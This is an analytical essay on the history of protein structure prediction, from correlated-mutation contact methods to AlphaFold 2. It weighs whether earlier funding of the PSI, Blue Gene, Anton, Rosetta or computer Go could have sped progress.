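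That kind of spending required somebody to see that more sequences would lead to better structure predictions. The review *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* points out that early methods for predicting contacts had too few related sequences, and that better methods happened to arrive as the databases were expanding. In 2005 a sponsor looking at protein structure prediction would have noticed the shortage of solved structures much more readily than the shortage of sequences from marine bacteria.

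## When the ideas behind AlphaFold became available

In 2002, Alan Lapedes of Los Alamos National Laboratory and two colleagues wrote *Using Sequence Alignments to Predict Protein Structure and Stability With High Accuracy* (Lapedes, Giraud and Jarzynski, 2012), and they posted it as a public preprint ten years later. They had found a good way to predict contacts from sequences alone, and the first limit they named was the shortage of sequences within protein families. Comparable methods became widely known only between 2009 and 2011, and AlphaFold 2 followed in 2020.

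For part of that time, researchers were waiting for data or for inventions from other fields. At other times the next step was already possible, but hardly anyone took it.

| Year | Step | Main tool, and when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Positions that mutate together predict some contacts | simple statistics on pairs |
| 2002–2011 | One model of the whole protein separates direct from indirect links | statistical physics; Boltzmann machines, 1980s |
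| 2016 | Deep networks clean up the map of predicted contacts | residual networks, December 2015 |
| 2018 | Networks predict distances instead of contacts | the same networks |
| 2020 | One network goes from the MSA to a finished structure | attention-based networks (transformers), 2017 |

### Why simple correlation misleads

In *Correlated mutations and residue contacts in proteins* (1994), Göbel, Sander and colleagues looked for positions that change together in 11 protein families and compared them with the known structures. Between 37% and 68% of the most strongly correlated pairs were real contacts, depending on the family. This was 1.4 to 5.1 times better than picking pairs at random, so in the worst case the method added little. Many of the wrong pairs were positions linked through a chain of contacts rather than touching directly.

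Suppose that in an invented protein, position A touches B and B touches C, but A and C are far apart. Each position carries a positive or a negative charge, and positions that touch have opposite charges in 80% of the family's sequences. A and C have the same charge when both differ from B or both match it, which happens in

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of the sequences. By chance it would be 50%, so A and C appear to be linked. Now suppose that a fourth position, D, also touches A, but that this pair has opposite charges in only 60% of sequences. Someone who ranks pairs by correlation would put the false contact between A and C above the real one between A and D.

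The solution is to hold B fixed. Among the sequences in which B is positive, A is negative 80% of the time, whatever charge C has. Once we know B, knowing C doesn't help us predict A, so there is no reason to think that A and C touch.

The 2015 review *Inferring Pairwise Interactions from Biological Data Using Maximum-Entropy Probability Models* lists statistical noise and the uneven sampling of species as sources of false signals, along with chains of contacts. Closely related organisms share many mutations inherited from a common ancestor, which can make two distant positions look linked.

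### One model for every position at once

A real protein has hundreds of positions, so there are never enough sequences to hold all the others fixed and count what remains. Researchers instead fit a single model to the whole family. It gives every possible sequence a probability,

P(sequence) = (1/Z) × exp( Σ h_i(A_i) + Σ e_ij(A_i, A_j) )

Here A_i is the amino acid at position i, h_i reflects how common that amino acid is there, and the coupling e_ij reflects how well the amino acids at positions i and j go together. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A computer adjusts the h and e values until the model reproduces how often each amino acid and each pair occurs in the MSA. In the example, the couplings between A and B and between B and C already produce the 68% agreement between A and C, so the fit leaves the coupling between A and C at zero.

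Z is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible sequence, and a protein of 55 amino acids has more than 10^71 of them. Weigt, White and colleagues (2008), in *Identification of direct residue contacts in protein–protein interaction by message passing*, used a shortcut from statistical physics to find contacts between pairs of bacterial signalling proteins. According to Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues (2011), in *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families*, the method's ten strongest pairs of positions were all true contacts. But the method was slow and could handle only 60 to 70 positions at a time.

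Morcos and colleagues, who included Weigt, replaced the repeated adjustment with a single calculation. They first worked out how far each pair of amino acids departs from chance,

C_ij(A, B) = f_ij(A, B) − f_i(A) × f_j(B)

where f is a frequency in the MSA. Inverting the table of all these values and reversing the signs gives approximate couplings. This was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster and could handle about 500 positions, so the team could test 131 protein families. On average, 84% of the 20 strongest pairs in each family were contacts. In one bacterial family, the new method got 19 of the top 20 right, compared with 13 for pair-by-pair statistics.

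Even some of the misses contained information about the structure. In another family, three of the top 20 pairs were far apart within a single copy of the protein. Seven copies join in a ring, and all three pairs were contacts between neighbouring copies.

Marks, Colwell and colleagues then showed in *3D Protein Structure Predicted from Sequence* (2011) that such contacts could be enough to work out a protein's shape. They started from a stretched-out chain, pulled the predicted contacts together and refined the result with standard molecular physics, without copying pieces of known structures. For 12 of 15 test proteins, the top-ranked model differed from the real structure by 2.7 to 4.8 ångströms over at least three-quarters of its length. The largest of the 15 had 258 positions, while earlier methods that didn't copy a related structure had worked mainly on proteins with fewer than 80.

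### From 1994 to 2009: neglect or too few sequences?

The mathematics was available well before 1994. Lapedes and his co-authors note that their fitting procedure is essentially the one used to train a simple Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network from the 1980s. Lapedes presented the idea at a conference in 1997, using simulated proteins. *Robust and accurate prediction of residue–residue interactions across protein interfaces*, a 2014 paper on contacts between proteins, cites the published version of that work alongside Weigt's for the problem of indirect correlations.

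In 2002 Lapedes and colleagues applied the method to 11 real protein families. It predicted contacts more accurately than the pair-by-pair method they believed was the best published. They also used it to predict how mutations would affect the stability of one small protein. The predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured melting temperatures of 12 versions of the protein. Without the couplings, the correlation was close to zero.

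Slow computers can't explain the lag. Each family took 40 to 60 hours on one 1 GHz processor, using a program that had barely been optimized, so an ordinary PC could have fitted all 11 families in under a month. A protein of 161 positions, such as one that Marks and colleagues folded in 2011, has about nine times as many pairs of positions as a protein of 55. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of pairs, one PC would have needed two or three weeks to fit the larger protein.

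The shortage of sequences is a better explanation, at least for the 1990s. For the SH3 family, a model of 55 positions has almost 600,000 couplings, and Lapedes and colleagues had 691 sequences from which to estimate them. By 2011, Marks and colleagues had about 9,000 sequences for SH3. For the Kunitz family, the number rose from 236 to about 2,000.

Morcos and colleagues tested how many sequences their method needed by discarding some from two large families. About 250 effective sequences were enough to get nearly all of the strongest pairs right. The effective number in their data was typically a third to a half of the total, so a family needed roughly 500 to 750 sequences. Ten of the 11 families from 2002 had more than 500, and five had more than 750. The best-studied families therefore had about enough sequences by 2002, but these were all short domains of at most 81 positions. Lapedes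 and colleagues had chosen them partly because they had so many known sequences.

The timing of later work also suggests that data had been the main obstacle. Between 2008 and 2012, three groups published ways to separate direct from indirect links: Weigt's group, a second using a different kind of statistics, and a third led by David Jones of University College London. By then there were hundreds of bacterial genomes to compare. Weigt's group chose bacterial signalling proteins because thousands of their sequences were already available. Researchers had not forgotten the problem either, since Chris Sander co-wrote both the 1994 paper and the 2011 papers by Marks and Morcos.

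Neglect probably explains some of the delay after 2002. A working method existed, it ran on a cheap PC, and the sequence databases were growing quickly. A few more people could have extended the method to other protein families as sequences came in, and found the faster calculation before 2011. That might have saved five years on the method itself.

It would have saved much less time on structure prediction as a whole, because most protein families still had too few known sequences. The methods of 2011 barely improved CASP results at first. *AlphaFold @ CASP13* attributes the small gain in 2014 to the lack of known relatives for most of the hardest targets.

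An earlier success could still have changed what sponsors funded. Lapedes and colleagues suggested making new sequences in the laboratory by producing many variants of a protein and selecting those that still worked. If their results had become well known in 2002, a sponsor would have had a specific reason to pay for more sequences, either made this way or obtained by sequencing more microbes.

### Treating contacts as an image

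Until about mid-2016, the best systems fed predicted contacts into established folding programs such as Rosetta. The next improvement came from image recognition. The couplings for a protein form a square grid, like an image, with one cell for each pair of positions, and real contacts form patterns in it. For example, two strands that lie side by side show up as a diagonal line, so a strong signal on such a line is more believable than an isolated one.

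In 2016, Jinbo Xu's group at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago trained a deep residual network to recognise these patterns, using solved structures as the correct answers. The network could use the whole grid to decide whether any one pair was in contact. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi calls this work the closest thing the field had to an AlexNet moment, because it was the first time deep learning made a real difference to structure prediction.

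Residual networks were less than a year old when Xu's group applied them to proteins, so the group could hardly have used them much sooner. Like AlphaGo's networks, they came from image recognition, which a sponsor of protein structure prediction would have been unlikely to fund. But simpler convolutional networks had been winning image competitions since 2012, and good coupling maps had been available since 2011. A team that combined the two in 2013 might have achieved part of Xu's improvement three years earlier, though nobody seems to have tested how large a part.

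### From contacts to distances

A contact prediction is a yes-or-no answer, usually about whether two positions are within 8 ångströms of each other. The first AlphaFold instead predicted a probability for each of many possible distances. Senior, Evans and colleagues report in *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* that these predictions guided all three of the methods DeepMind used for the hardest targets in 2018.

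Xu's group had independently started predicting distances, and posted its results a few weeks before those of CASP13 came out. It kept only the most likely distance for each pair, while DeepMind used all the probabilities. The program turned them into a score for the whole structure,

score = − Σ log( p_ij(d_ij) / p_ref(d_ij) )

where d_ij is the distance between positions i and j in the trial structure, p_ij is the network's probability for that distance, and p_ref is the probability one would expect without knowing the sequence. The program then moved the chain in small steps to lower the score.

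Suppose the network gives a pair of residues a 55% chance of being 14 ångströms apart and a 45% chance of being 6 apart. A method that keeps only the most likely distance will pull them toward 14. If the rest of the protein fits together only when they are 6 apart, AlphaFold can place them there with only a small penalty, because that distance is nearly as likely as 14.

None of this needed new data, faster chips or unfamiliar mathematics. Researchers had been deriving energy scores from the distances in known structures for years. *AlphaFold @ CASP13* attributes the delay to habit, because the routine of predicting contacts and passing them to a complicated folding program was so well established that few people questioned it. Even DeepMind's team switched to the simple method only about halfway through the competition.

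Distance prediction could therefore have followed Xu's first network almost immediately, in late 2016 or 2017. DeepMind developed it by employing machine-learning specialists and working with people who knew proteins. David Silver, from the AlphaGo team, co-authored its CASP13 paper, as did Jones, whose group had published one of the methods for finding direct links.

### One network from start to finish

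Earlier systems, including the first AlphaFold, reduced the MSA to a table of statistics about pairs of positions before passing it to the main network. AlphaFold 2's network takes the sequences themselves as input. It uses attention, a method in which the network calculates how much weight to give each piece of its input. It can give little weight to a sequence that doesn't belong in the MSA, and it can detect patterns that involve three or more positions at once. Attention became widely used after researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017.

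AlphaFold 2 is also trained end to end, so training uses errors in the final structure to adjust every part of the network. A system that predicts each distance separately can produce distances that don't fit together in three dimensions, and a separate program then has to find the structure that matches them most closely. An end-to-end network is trained on the structure itself, so it has to learn to avoid such contradictions.

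AlQuraishi built an end-to-end system before DeepMind did, as did John Ingraham and colleagues at about the same time. Both systems were public by the end of 2018. Neither could compete with the best methods, because they used little or no information from related sequences. AlQuraishi later called that choice a possible strategic mistake. His group had also spent two years on networks that work directly with atoms in three dimensions, as AlphaFold 2's last stage does. He wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that the networks' heavy computing requirements had slowed the work. This is direct evidence that a lack of resources delayed a relevant idea.

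Jumper and colleagues tested the importance of AlphaFold 2's components by retraining the network without them. Most of the changes lowered accuracy by only a few points, compared with the gain of about 27 points over the first AlphaFold:

- Leaving out similar known structures, which the network can use as templates, made very little difference.
- Replacing the raw MSA with statistics on pairs also had a fairly small effect.
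- Replacing the triangle updates with a simpler kind of attention did more harm, and so did training without the errors from the final structure.
- The largest loss came from removing two components together: the geometric form of attention in the final module, and the step that feeds the structure back through the network for refinement. Removing either one alone did much less damage.

The last result suggests that some components can partly replace each other. No single invention explains AlphaFold 2, so a team that missed one or two of its ideas could still have come close. This fits Christiano's view of progress better than Yudkowsky's account of a missing piece.

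But the simplified networks in these tests still used attention and many other recent methods, so the tests don't show how well a team could have done with the tools of 2015.

The ablations also show how hard it was to tell which ideas mattered. Days after CASP14, AlQuraishi guessed the main parts of the design from DeepMind's brief presentation and ranked the use of raw sequences as most important, but on its own that turned out to be one of the less important changes. A sponsor in 2017 would have known even less about which ideas to fund and would have had to pay to try many.

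If attention was essential, a well-funded team is unlikely to have had all the ideas before 2018, and adapting them to proteins would have taken at least another year. The ideas behind AlphaFold 2 would then have become available around 2019. Those behind the first AlphaFold became available in 2016 or 2017. DeepMind therefore finished each system only a year or two after the ideas were available, which is about how long such a system takes to build. A team that had been working on proteins since 2010 might have invented its own substitute for attention, but this is speculation.

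### The groups close behind

Protein prediction already had plenty of researchers. *AlphaFold @ CASP13* estimates that dozens of academic groups, with perhaps a few hundred researchers in total, were working on it in 2018. DeepMind had about ten. But the academic groups had few professional software engineers, and their students and junior researchers came and went. The groups also tended to keep new methods to themselves until the next CASP, while DeepMind's researchers could share results with each other every day.

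At CASP13 the academic groups were not far behind AlphaFold. Xu's group and Yang Zhang's group at the University of Michigan, which came second, had made separate advances that together might have rivalled it. DeepMind explained its method in enough detail for others to reproduce it quickly. In January 2020 David Baker's group at the University of Washington published trRosetta, a system very similar to the first AlphaFold that also predicted the angles between amino acids.

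Baker's group came second at CASP14, but AlphaFold's lead had become much larger. The first AlphaFold made the best prediction for about a third of the targets in 2018. According to *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlphaFold 2 did so for 88 of 97. For some proteins, it scored almost 90 while the next best method scored about 20, no better than a random guess.

The academic results of 2020 were probably better than the field would have achieved without DeepMind, because the academic groups had spent two years building on the first AlphaFold. But DeepMind's success may also have held those results back by persuading some researchers to leave the problem alone. AlQuraishi wrote after CASP13 that he and nearly everyone he had talked to were reconsidering whether to stay in the field.

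Baker's group then built RoseTTAFold, which also passes information between sequences, pairs and three-dimensional coordinates. DeepMind had announced its CASP14 result on 30 November 2020. On 15 July 2021, Fortune (2021) reported that DeepMind had just published the full method and code. The RoseTTAFold paper came out the same day, so Baker's group had worked from the outline DeepMind presented at CASP14. RoseTTAFold was clearly more accurate than the academic entries at CASP14, but less accurate than AlphaFold 2.

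An academic laboratory thus closed much of the gap with AlphaFold 2 in under eight months without DeepMind's budget. It had a rough description of a working design, which nobody had in 2018. RoseTTAFold is therefore good evidence about the hindsight counterfactual, because a group with ordinary academic funding made this much progress knowing only part of the design. It is much weaker evidence of how soon Baker's group would have found the design on its own.

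### How many years DeepMind saved

AlQuraishi guessed that the field might have combined Xu's and Zhang's advances by 2020, which would mean the first AlphaFold saved about two years.

Estimates of how early AlphaFold 2 arrived are larger and less certain. In 2018 AlQuraishi privately expected that most targets would not score above 90 until the late 2020s. AlphaFold 2's median score across all targets was 92.4 in 2020, so by that forecast it arrived seven to nine years early. Extrapolating the trend in the hardest category from 2016 gives an estimate of about five years early.

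AlQuraishi made his forecast knowing that DeepMind had entered the field, so it wasn't an estimate of what would have happened without DeepMind. Removing DeepMind would push the date later, but there are two stronger reasons to move it earlier. First, he based the forecast on how hard he believed the problem was, and after CASP14 he said it had turned out to be easier in some ways than people thought. It would have been easier for academic groups too. Second, those groups were ahead of his schedule. He had expected a typical error of about 4 ångströms by 2022, and the second-best group was already near that level in 2020, though it had help from the first AlphaFold's published ideas.

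Transformers were also spreading through machine learning at the time, and several academic groups already had parts of the design. Without DeepMind, one of these groups would probably have reached AlphaFold 2's accuracy between 2023 and 2027, three to seven years after DeepMind did. A date near 2023 assumes that academic groups would have pooled their methods much faster than they did before 2018.

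## What earlier large investments in protein folding achieved

Governments and companies spent heavily on protein research long before DeepMind started working on proteins. Programmes to solve protein structures in bulk cost about $2 billion worldwide between 2000 and 2015, and IBM committed $100 million to a supercomputer that it promoted as a machine for protein folding. Most of this money paid for things other than predicting structures from sequences. Scores in CASP's hardest category hardly changed from about 2002 to 2012, but this doesn't show that prediction had plenty of money and lacked a method.

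| Programme | Years | Budget | What the money bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein Structure Initiative | 2000–2015 | $765 million up to 2010 | structures solved by experiment |
| IBM's Blue Gene | from 1999 | $100 million | a new kind of supercomputer, and simulations of how proteins move |
| Folding@home | from 2000 | research grants and donated computer time | simulations of how proteins move |
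| D. E. Shaw Research's Anton | first machine in 2008 | private | simulations of how proteins move |
| Rosetta | from the late 1990s | research grants and donated computer time | structure prediction |

### Buying enough templates

NIGMS, the general medical sciences institute of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), ran the Protein Structure Initiative (PSI). Its planners met twice in 1998. According to NIGMS's *Protein Structure Initiative Meeting*, the proposal was to sort proteins into families by comparing their sequences, then solve one structure from each family by experiment. Computers would model the rest by homology modelling, which predicts a protein's structure from that of a relative. An early estimate was that 16,000 carefully chosen structures would cover about 90% of all proteins.

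The PSI aimed to get predicted structures for most proteins, but it planned to make prediction easy by ensuring that every protein had a relative with a solved structure. CASP's hardest category tests prediction for proteins without such a relative.

A panel of outside scientists assessed the programme in 2007. NIGMS's *Report of the Protein Structure Initiative Assessment Panel* gives the budget as $340.6 million for the first phase and a projected $424.8 million for the second, which ran to 2010. By the time of the assessment, the centres had solved 2,700 structures. The panel put the cost of each at nearly $100,000. Dividing total spending to that point by 2,700 gives a higher figure, about $200,000, perhaps because the total includes the cost of setting up the centres.

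The structures were unusually varied. Of the protein chains that the PSI solved, 71% were unlike any already in the archive, compared with 16% of those solved outside its large centres. Even so, the panel concluded that the plan could not succeed. A recent analysis had sorted ten million known sequences into about 300,000 families, and only about 10,000 of these had a member with a known structure. At $100,000 each, covering the rest would have cost

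290,000 × $100,000 = $29 billion

and new genomes kept adding families. Jeremy Berg, the director of NIGMS, replied that most new families had only one or a few known members. Structures for the large families could still cover a substantial share of proteins.

The PSI spent very little on prediction methods. The panel described its spending on modelling as "only a small fraction" of its spending on experiments, and thought this might have reduced the value of the structures. In his reply, Berg put the cost of all 14 research, modelling and outreach centres at about $65 million that year, including $40 million for the four large structure-solving centres. The remaining $25 million is a rough upper limit for modelling, but it also covered six centres that developed laboratory technology, so modelling probably received a few million dollars a year.

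### What a simulation computes

Blue Gene, Folding@home and Anton all used molecular dynamics, which follows every atom of a protein and of the water around it. Suits, Pitman and colleagues, in *Overview of molecular dynamics techniques and early scientific results*, IBM's own account from 2005, explain the method. The program repeats a short loop:

1. Use the positions of all the atoms to calculate the forces between them. Chemical bonds act like stiff springs, opposite charges attract, and atoms that come too close repel each other.
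2. Move every atom a little way, using Newton's laws: new position = old position + velocity × Δt + ½ × (force / mass) × Δt².
3. Update the velocities and start again.

The time step Δt has to be about one femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, because bonded atoms vibrate so quickly that a longer step would miss the motion. A typical run at the time had ten million steps, so it covered only ten nanoseconds. The fastest-folding proteins take microseconds to fold, and many take milliseconds or longer.

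Buying more processors speeds up a simulation only up to a point. The processors can divide the atoms among them, but they must finish each time step before starting the next. *Biomolecular Modeling in the Era of Petascale Computing* describes the difficulty as dividing a fairly small amount of work among many processors at each step, and doing this a billion times in a row for each simulated microsecond. A computer that completed 100,000 steps a second would need almost four months to simulate a millisecond.

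A crude estimate of the total work appears in TechGlimpse's *IBM’s Blue Gene exploring Protein Folding mystery*, a blog post that doesn't give its source. It takes a protein in water with 32,000 atoms, which makes about a billion pairs, and simulates 100 microseconds:

10^11 steps × 10^9 pairs × 1,000 instructions = 10^23 instructions

A machine that carried out 10^15 instructions a second would need about three years to simulate roughly 100 microseconds of a protein's motion. Each microsecond takes about 10^21 instructions, so AlphaFold 2's training run, at roughly 2.4 × 10^21 operations, used about as much computing as simulating one protein for two or three microseconds. This comparison overstates AlphaFold 2's advantage, because real simulation programs save a great deal of work by approximating the forces between distant atoms. But a simulation has to start again for every new protein,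 while the training run happens only once.

In principle, simulation can also predict structure, because the chain should end up in its natural shape if the simulated forces are accurate and the run is long enough. Researchers who paid for simulation were therefore addressing prediction to some extent, although most wanted to know how a protein folds and how it moves afterwards.

### Blue Gene's two goals

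IBM announced Blue Gene in December 1999. Salon's *Blue Gene* (1999) reported that week that the computer would be 1,000 times as powerful as Deep Blue and could be running within five years. In *Blue Gene*, IBM's Allen, Almasi and colleagues (2001) aimed to understand the mechanisms of folding through large simulations and to explore new designs for computers with huge numbers of processors, rather than to win CASP.

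Dave Turek, an IBM executive, later said that the company had never really intended Blue Gene to be only a protein-folding machine. IBM wanted an application that everybody could understand and needed a computer this fast. It also had a commercial motive. Physics World pointed out in 2003 that IBM knew success would transform the computing industry.

Blue Gene was a great success as a computer. IBM developed the first version with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and it became the fastest computer in the world in 2004. The folding research was much smaller. In their first experiment, Suits and colleagues studied a protein fragment of 16 amino acids, using ordinary IBM machines because Blue Gene wasn't ready. They acknowledged that the machine's design and the scientific objectives had changed since 1999. IBM later had its own Blue Gene at its Watson research centre, where most of the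 biology work was molecular simulation (Fitch, 2007).

By 2007 there seems to have been a hardware overhang: a computer with protein folding as its showcase was fast enough to train AlphaFold 2, but nobody knew how to write the program. The Livermore computer eventually reached a peak of 596 trillion operations a second. At 17% of that speed, the share OpenAI assumes for ordinary processors, it could have done the arithmetic of AlphaFold 2's final training run in about nine months. The Watson machine had roughly a fifth of the speed and would have taken about four years. Both estimates ignore limits on memory and on communication between processors, which would have slowed the work.

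### Many short runs

Vijay Pande's group at Stanford University started Folding@home in October 2000. Volunteers installed a program that ran pieces of a simulation whenever their computers were idle. In 2007 their machines together passed 10^15 operations a second, before any single supercomputer did.

Home computers can't share one long simulation, because they would have to exchange results after every simulated femtosecond, so Folding@home ran thousands of separate short ones. Suppose a protein waits ten microseconds on average, then folds in one sudden jump. A ten-nanosecond run has about a one in a thousand chance of including the jump, so about ten out of 10,000 runs should include it.

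This fails when folding takes several stages, each too slow for a short run. Researchers got around that by sorting the shapes from all the runs into bins and counting how often the protein moved from one bin to another:

T_ij = (moves from bin i to bin j) / (all moves that start in bin i)

Multiplying the table T by itself projects the motion well beyond the length of any single run. IBM's study of the 16-amino-acid fragment used the same approach with 237 runs.

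Simulation worked for small proteins. In 2002 Pande's group simulated the folding of a designed protein with 23 amino acids and matched its measured folding time. By 2010 it had simulated a protein with 39 amino acids that takes about a millisecond to fold. These results concerned how, and how fast, proteins with known structures fold, and they did little to improve CASP scores.

### What Anton showed

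David Shaw, a former computer science professor who had made his fortune with a hedge fund, set up a research institute in New York that built Anton, a supercomputer with chips designed almost solely for molecular dynamics. In 2010 Anton simulated a millisecond of a protein's motion, more than 100 times the previous record, according to insideHPC's *D.E. Shaw Supercomputer Sets Protein-folding Record* (2010). The protein was already folded at the start, so the simulation showed how it moved in its folded shape.

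The best evidence about folding came a year later, when Shaw's researchers simulated 12 small proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids, chosen because they fold quickly. All 12 folded by themselves into shapes close to those found by experiment, then unfolded and refolded many times. The same rules for the forces worked for every protein. The physical approach was therefore sound, at least for proteins like these, and it needed no related sequences or training on solved structures.

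It was hopeless as a practical way to predict most structures. Anton could simulate a little over ten microseconds a day. A protein that takes a second to fold would have kept it busy for

1,000,000 microseconds / 10 microseconds a day = 100,000 days

or about 270 years. Larger proteins also need more water around them, which makes every step slower.

In 2012 the institute took rough models of 24 proteins from CASP and simulated each for at least 100 microseconds, over 100 times as long as earlier attempts, to see whether the models would settle into the correct structure. Most drifted further from it. The researchers compared these runs with others that started from the correct structure and concluded that the main problem was errors in the simulated forces, which a faster Anton would not have fixed.

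### Rosetta and the price of more guesses

Of the five programmes, only Rosetta aimed mainly at structure prediction. David Baker's group at the University of Washington developed it in the late 1990s. Rosetta cuts the target sequence into short pieces and looks up the shapes that similar pieces take in known structures. It then joins these shapes at random, keeping changes that improve an energy score, and repeats the process many thousands of times to produce candidate structures. The group picks its prediction from the candidates with the lowest energy.

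In 2005 Baker's group reported predictions within 1.5 ångströms for some proteins of fewer than 85 amino acids, and named the search through possible shapes as the main bottleneck. The natural remedy was more computing, which volunteers provided through Rosetta@home from 2005. At the 2006 CASP, Rosetta also ran for a few hours on IBM's Watson machine. Mueller (2006), in *SDSC Helps Speed High-Tech Drug Design*, reports that Rosetta produced about 120,000 candidate structures on more than 40,000 processors in under three hours, a job that had previously taken many weeks. The run used up to 14 processor-years, apparently for one protein.

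CASP scores stayed flat anyway. One reason may be that extra computing helped slowly, since Rosetta gained between 0.3 and 3 points for each tenfold increase in the tests described earlier. The number of possible shapes grows exponentially with the length of the chain. If each amino acid can take ten positions, a rough figure that Suits and colleagues use, a chain of 100 has 10^100 shapes, and a blind search with ten times more computing could handle a chain just one amino acid longer. Rosetta searched far more efficiently than that, but it still faced exponential growth in the number of shapes.

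Rosetta had no single budget. Baker was an investigator of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, and the National Science Foundation helped fund the supercomputer centre that adapted his program. NIGMS estimated that the Hughes institute spent $20 million a year on all structural biology, so Baker's share was presumably a small part of that. His group nonetheless worked on the problem for more than two decades and was well placed to build RoseTTAFold in 2021. Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins.

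### No method, or no money for prediction?

Rosetta and Anton most strongly support the view that more money would not have helped. In both cases, researchers said what they lacked and then received an enormous amount of it, but neither project solved structure prediction. A sponsor in 2005 who simply multiplied the budgets of existing projects would have got more candidate structures and longer simulations.

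Asking experts would not necessarily have led to a better choice. The 2007 panel included Michael Levitt, who later shared a Nobel Prize for computer models of molecules. It recommended more work on computational methods, but its example of a fundamental shortcoming in structure prediction was the need for accurate physical descriptions of the forces between atoms, which AlphaFold 2 succeeded without. The panel's report doesn't mention finding contacts from related sequences, although Lapedes and his colleagues had already written their 2002 paper on that approach.

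The other view is that earlier investments prove nothing about sustained funding of prediction, because nobody had tried it. This is right about the largest sums. The PSI's money went to experiments and IBM's went to a computer, so there was little reason to expect either to produce a better prediction method as a by-product.

But prediction was poorly funded only in comparison with the PSI. Even at $100,000 a year each, the few hundred academics working on prediction in 2018 would have cost $20–30 million annually. A team of ten, the size of DeepMind's, would have cost $3.3 million a year at the pay used earlier for AI researchers, or about 4% of the PSI's annual budget. The field could have paid for many such teams, but it had spread its money across dozens of groups.

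The PSI shows that concentrated money can improve methods. When it began, nobody knew whether an automated process could take a protein from gene sequence to solved crystal structure. The centres built one for proteins that were easy to work with, and the number of novel chains they solved per quarter doubled between mid-2005 and mid-2006. Prediction might have improved in the same way if a large team had been given a clear target, such as a CASP score, and the freedom to abandon physics-based methods. Such a team might also have worked on better force fields for its first ten years. The failed investments are strong evidence against paying for faster computers to run the methods of the day, but weak evidence about what a team free to look for new methods would have achieved.

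### Structures that became training data

The PSI contributed to AlphaFold in a way its planners had not intended. Its centres produced nearly 7,000 structures over 15 years, according to RCSB PDB's *Structural Biology Highlights*. DeepMind later trained AlphaFold on the archive that included them. In 2007 the panel found "no compelling evidence" that further novel structures would make a decisive difference to homology modelling. The panel did not consider their value as training data.

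This contribution was modest. The PSI's structures made up about 4% of the PDB by the end of 2020, or 8% with those from similar programmes in other countries. They mattered more than their share of the archive because they were so varied. The panel estimated that the PSI had provided the structures for about 15% of the protein families with a known structure. The number of distinct proteins in the archive was growing by about 17% a year in the late 2000s, so without the PSI the archive would have been about one year behind. By another count, the PSI supplied about 40% of the novel structures solved in its first seven years, which would put the delay at about two years.

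Even two years may not have changed when AlphaFold arrived, because the archive probably had enough structures well before the sequence databases and the ideas were ready. If full accuracy needs many more structures than OpenFold's short training runs suggest, the PSI contributed more.

The PSI also supplied most of the proteins for the CASP tests of the mid-2000s. Its centres could say months ahead which structures they expected to solve. Funding for experiments thus helped support CASP, which later showed how good AlphaFold was.

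Simulation research contributed to AlphaFold through people who had worked on it. John Jumper, who helped develop AlphaFold, spent about three years on protein simulations at D. E. Shaw Research before his doctorate, while Anton was setting its records.

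## Why funders passed over both problems

Both problems were well known. Protein research attracted billions of dollars before DeepMind started working on it, though little of that went to structure prediction, and Go was the obvious challenge for computer scientists after chess. The lack of money could be due to poor commercial prospects, apparent difficulty, grants too small to pay for engineers, rivalry between research groups, or a preference for experiments. DeepMind's timing complicates the question because it may have waited until both problems were solvable.

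### A million-dollar prize that nobody came close to winning

In the mid-1980s the Taiwanese industrialist Ing Chang-ki offered $1 million for the first Go program to beat a professional, according to R&D World. His foundation opened its tournament for programs to entrants worldwide in 1986. Smart Games, which publishes the program Many Faces of Go, says the foundation existed to promote Go and new rules for the game.

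computer-go.info's *1998 Ing Computer Goe Cup* (1998) explains how the prize worked. The winning program received about $5,000 and could then challenge three young players, starting with a handicap one stone smaller than the previous year's winner had needed. If it won at least two of the three games, it collected a larger prize and played again with one stone fewer. The full prize of just over $1 million required winning with no handicap. The young players were about as strong as the best Europeans, so a program could have won the money without being anywhere near Lee Sedol's level.

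HandTalk won with 11 stones in 1997. *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships*, on computer-go.info, reports that the 2000 champion program, Wulu, lost all three of its games with nine stones. The offer expired in 2000, so a program would have had to gain 11 stones in three years, when programs usually gained about one a year. R&D World links the expiry to Ing's death, but the 1998 page already refers to him as "the late Mr. Ing", so his foundation had kept the offer open after he died.

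The main annual tournament after that, the Computer Olympiad, offered no prize money, so the biggest financial reward for progress in Go disappeared six years before Monte Carlo tree search made rapid progress possible. If the prize had stayed open, it still would not have paid for a project like AlphaGo, whose team would have cost at least $2.5 million a year even at half the pay assumed earlier.

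### Who wrote the Go programs

Until 1998, nearly every Go program had a single author. The entrants in that year's Ing Cup included Chen Zhixing, a retired chemistry professor who had written HandTalk; a software developer at the airline KLM; a PhD student in Taiwan; and an unemployed 34-year-old.

The Japanese state paid for some of this work. Martin Müller, who wrote the program Explorer, held a fellowship from Japan's science agency at a government laboratory in Tsukuba. But the fellowship supported one researcher, not a project on the scale of Deep Blue. Researchers were certainly interested in Go, since almost half the papers submitted to a conference on computer games in Tsukuba that November were about it.

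Programs written by teams first appeared in 1998 and came first, second and fifth in another tournament, the FOST Cup, which suggests that extra people helped. But Wulu, the program that lost despite a nine-stone handicap in 2000, had four authors in 1998. With the methods of the time, going from one programmer to four did not bring Go programs close to professional strength.

### What sponsors gained from chess

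A few people made a living from Go software. Chen had founded a company to develop his programs, and another entrant, Michael Reiss, gave his occupation as Go programmer. There is no sign that the market could have supported a large team.

Companies sold chess programs too, but IBM's main benefit from Deep Blue was publicity. Chess also suited a computer manufacturer because faster machines played better by a predictable amount. Thompson and colleagues report that the Deep Blue team, when planning its hardware, expected each tenfold increase in speed to add 200 Elo points. IBM could therefore estimate how much computing power it needed to beat Kasparov.

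Nobody could make that calculation for Go before 2006, because faster processors did little for Go programs. After 2006 it was possible, but the answer was discouraging. Crazy Stone's later rating was about 1,600 points below Lee Sedol's. At 100 points per doubling, closing that gap takes 16 doublings, or

2^16 ≈ 65,000 times as much computing

A sponsor who reasoned as IBM had would have concluded that the project was hopeless. This was correct for the methods of the time, but it was not evidence of what a better method could do.

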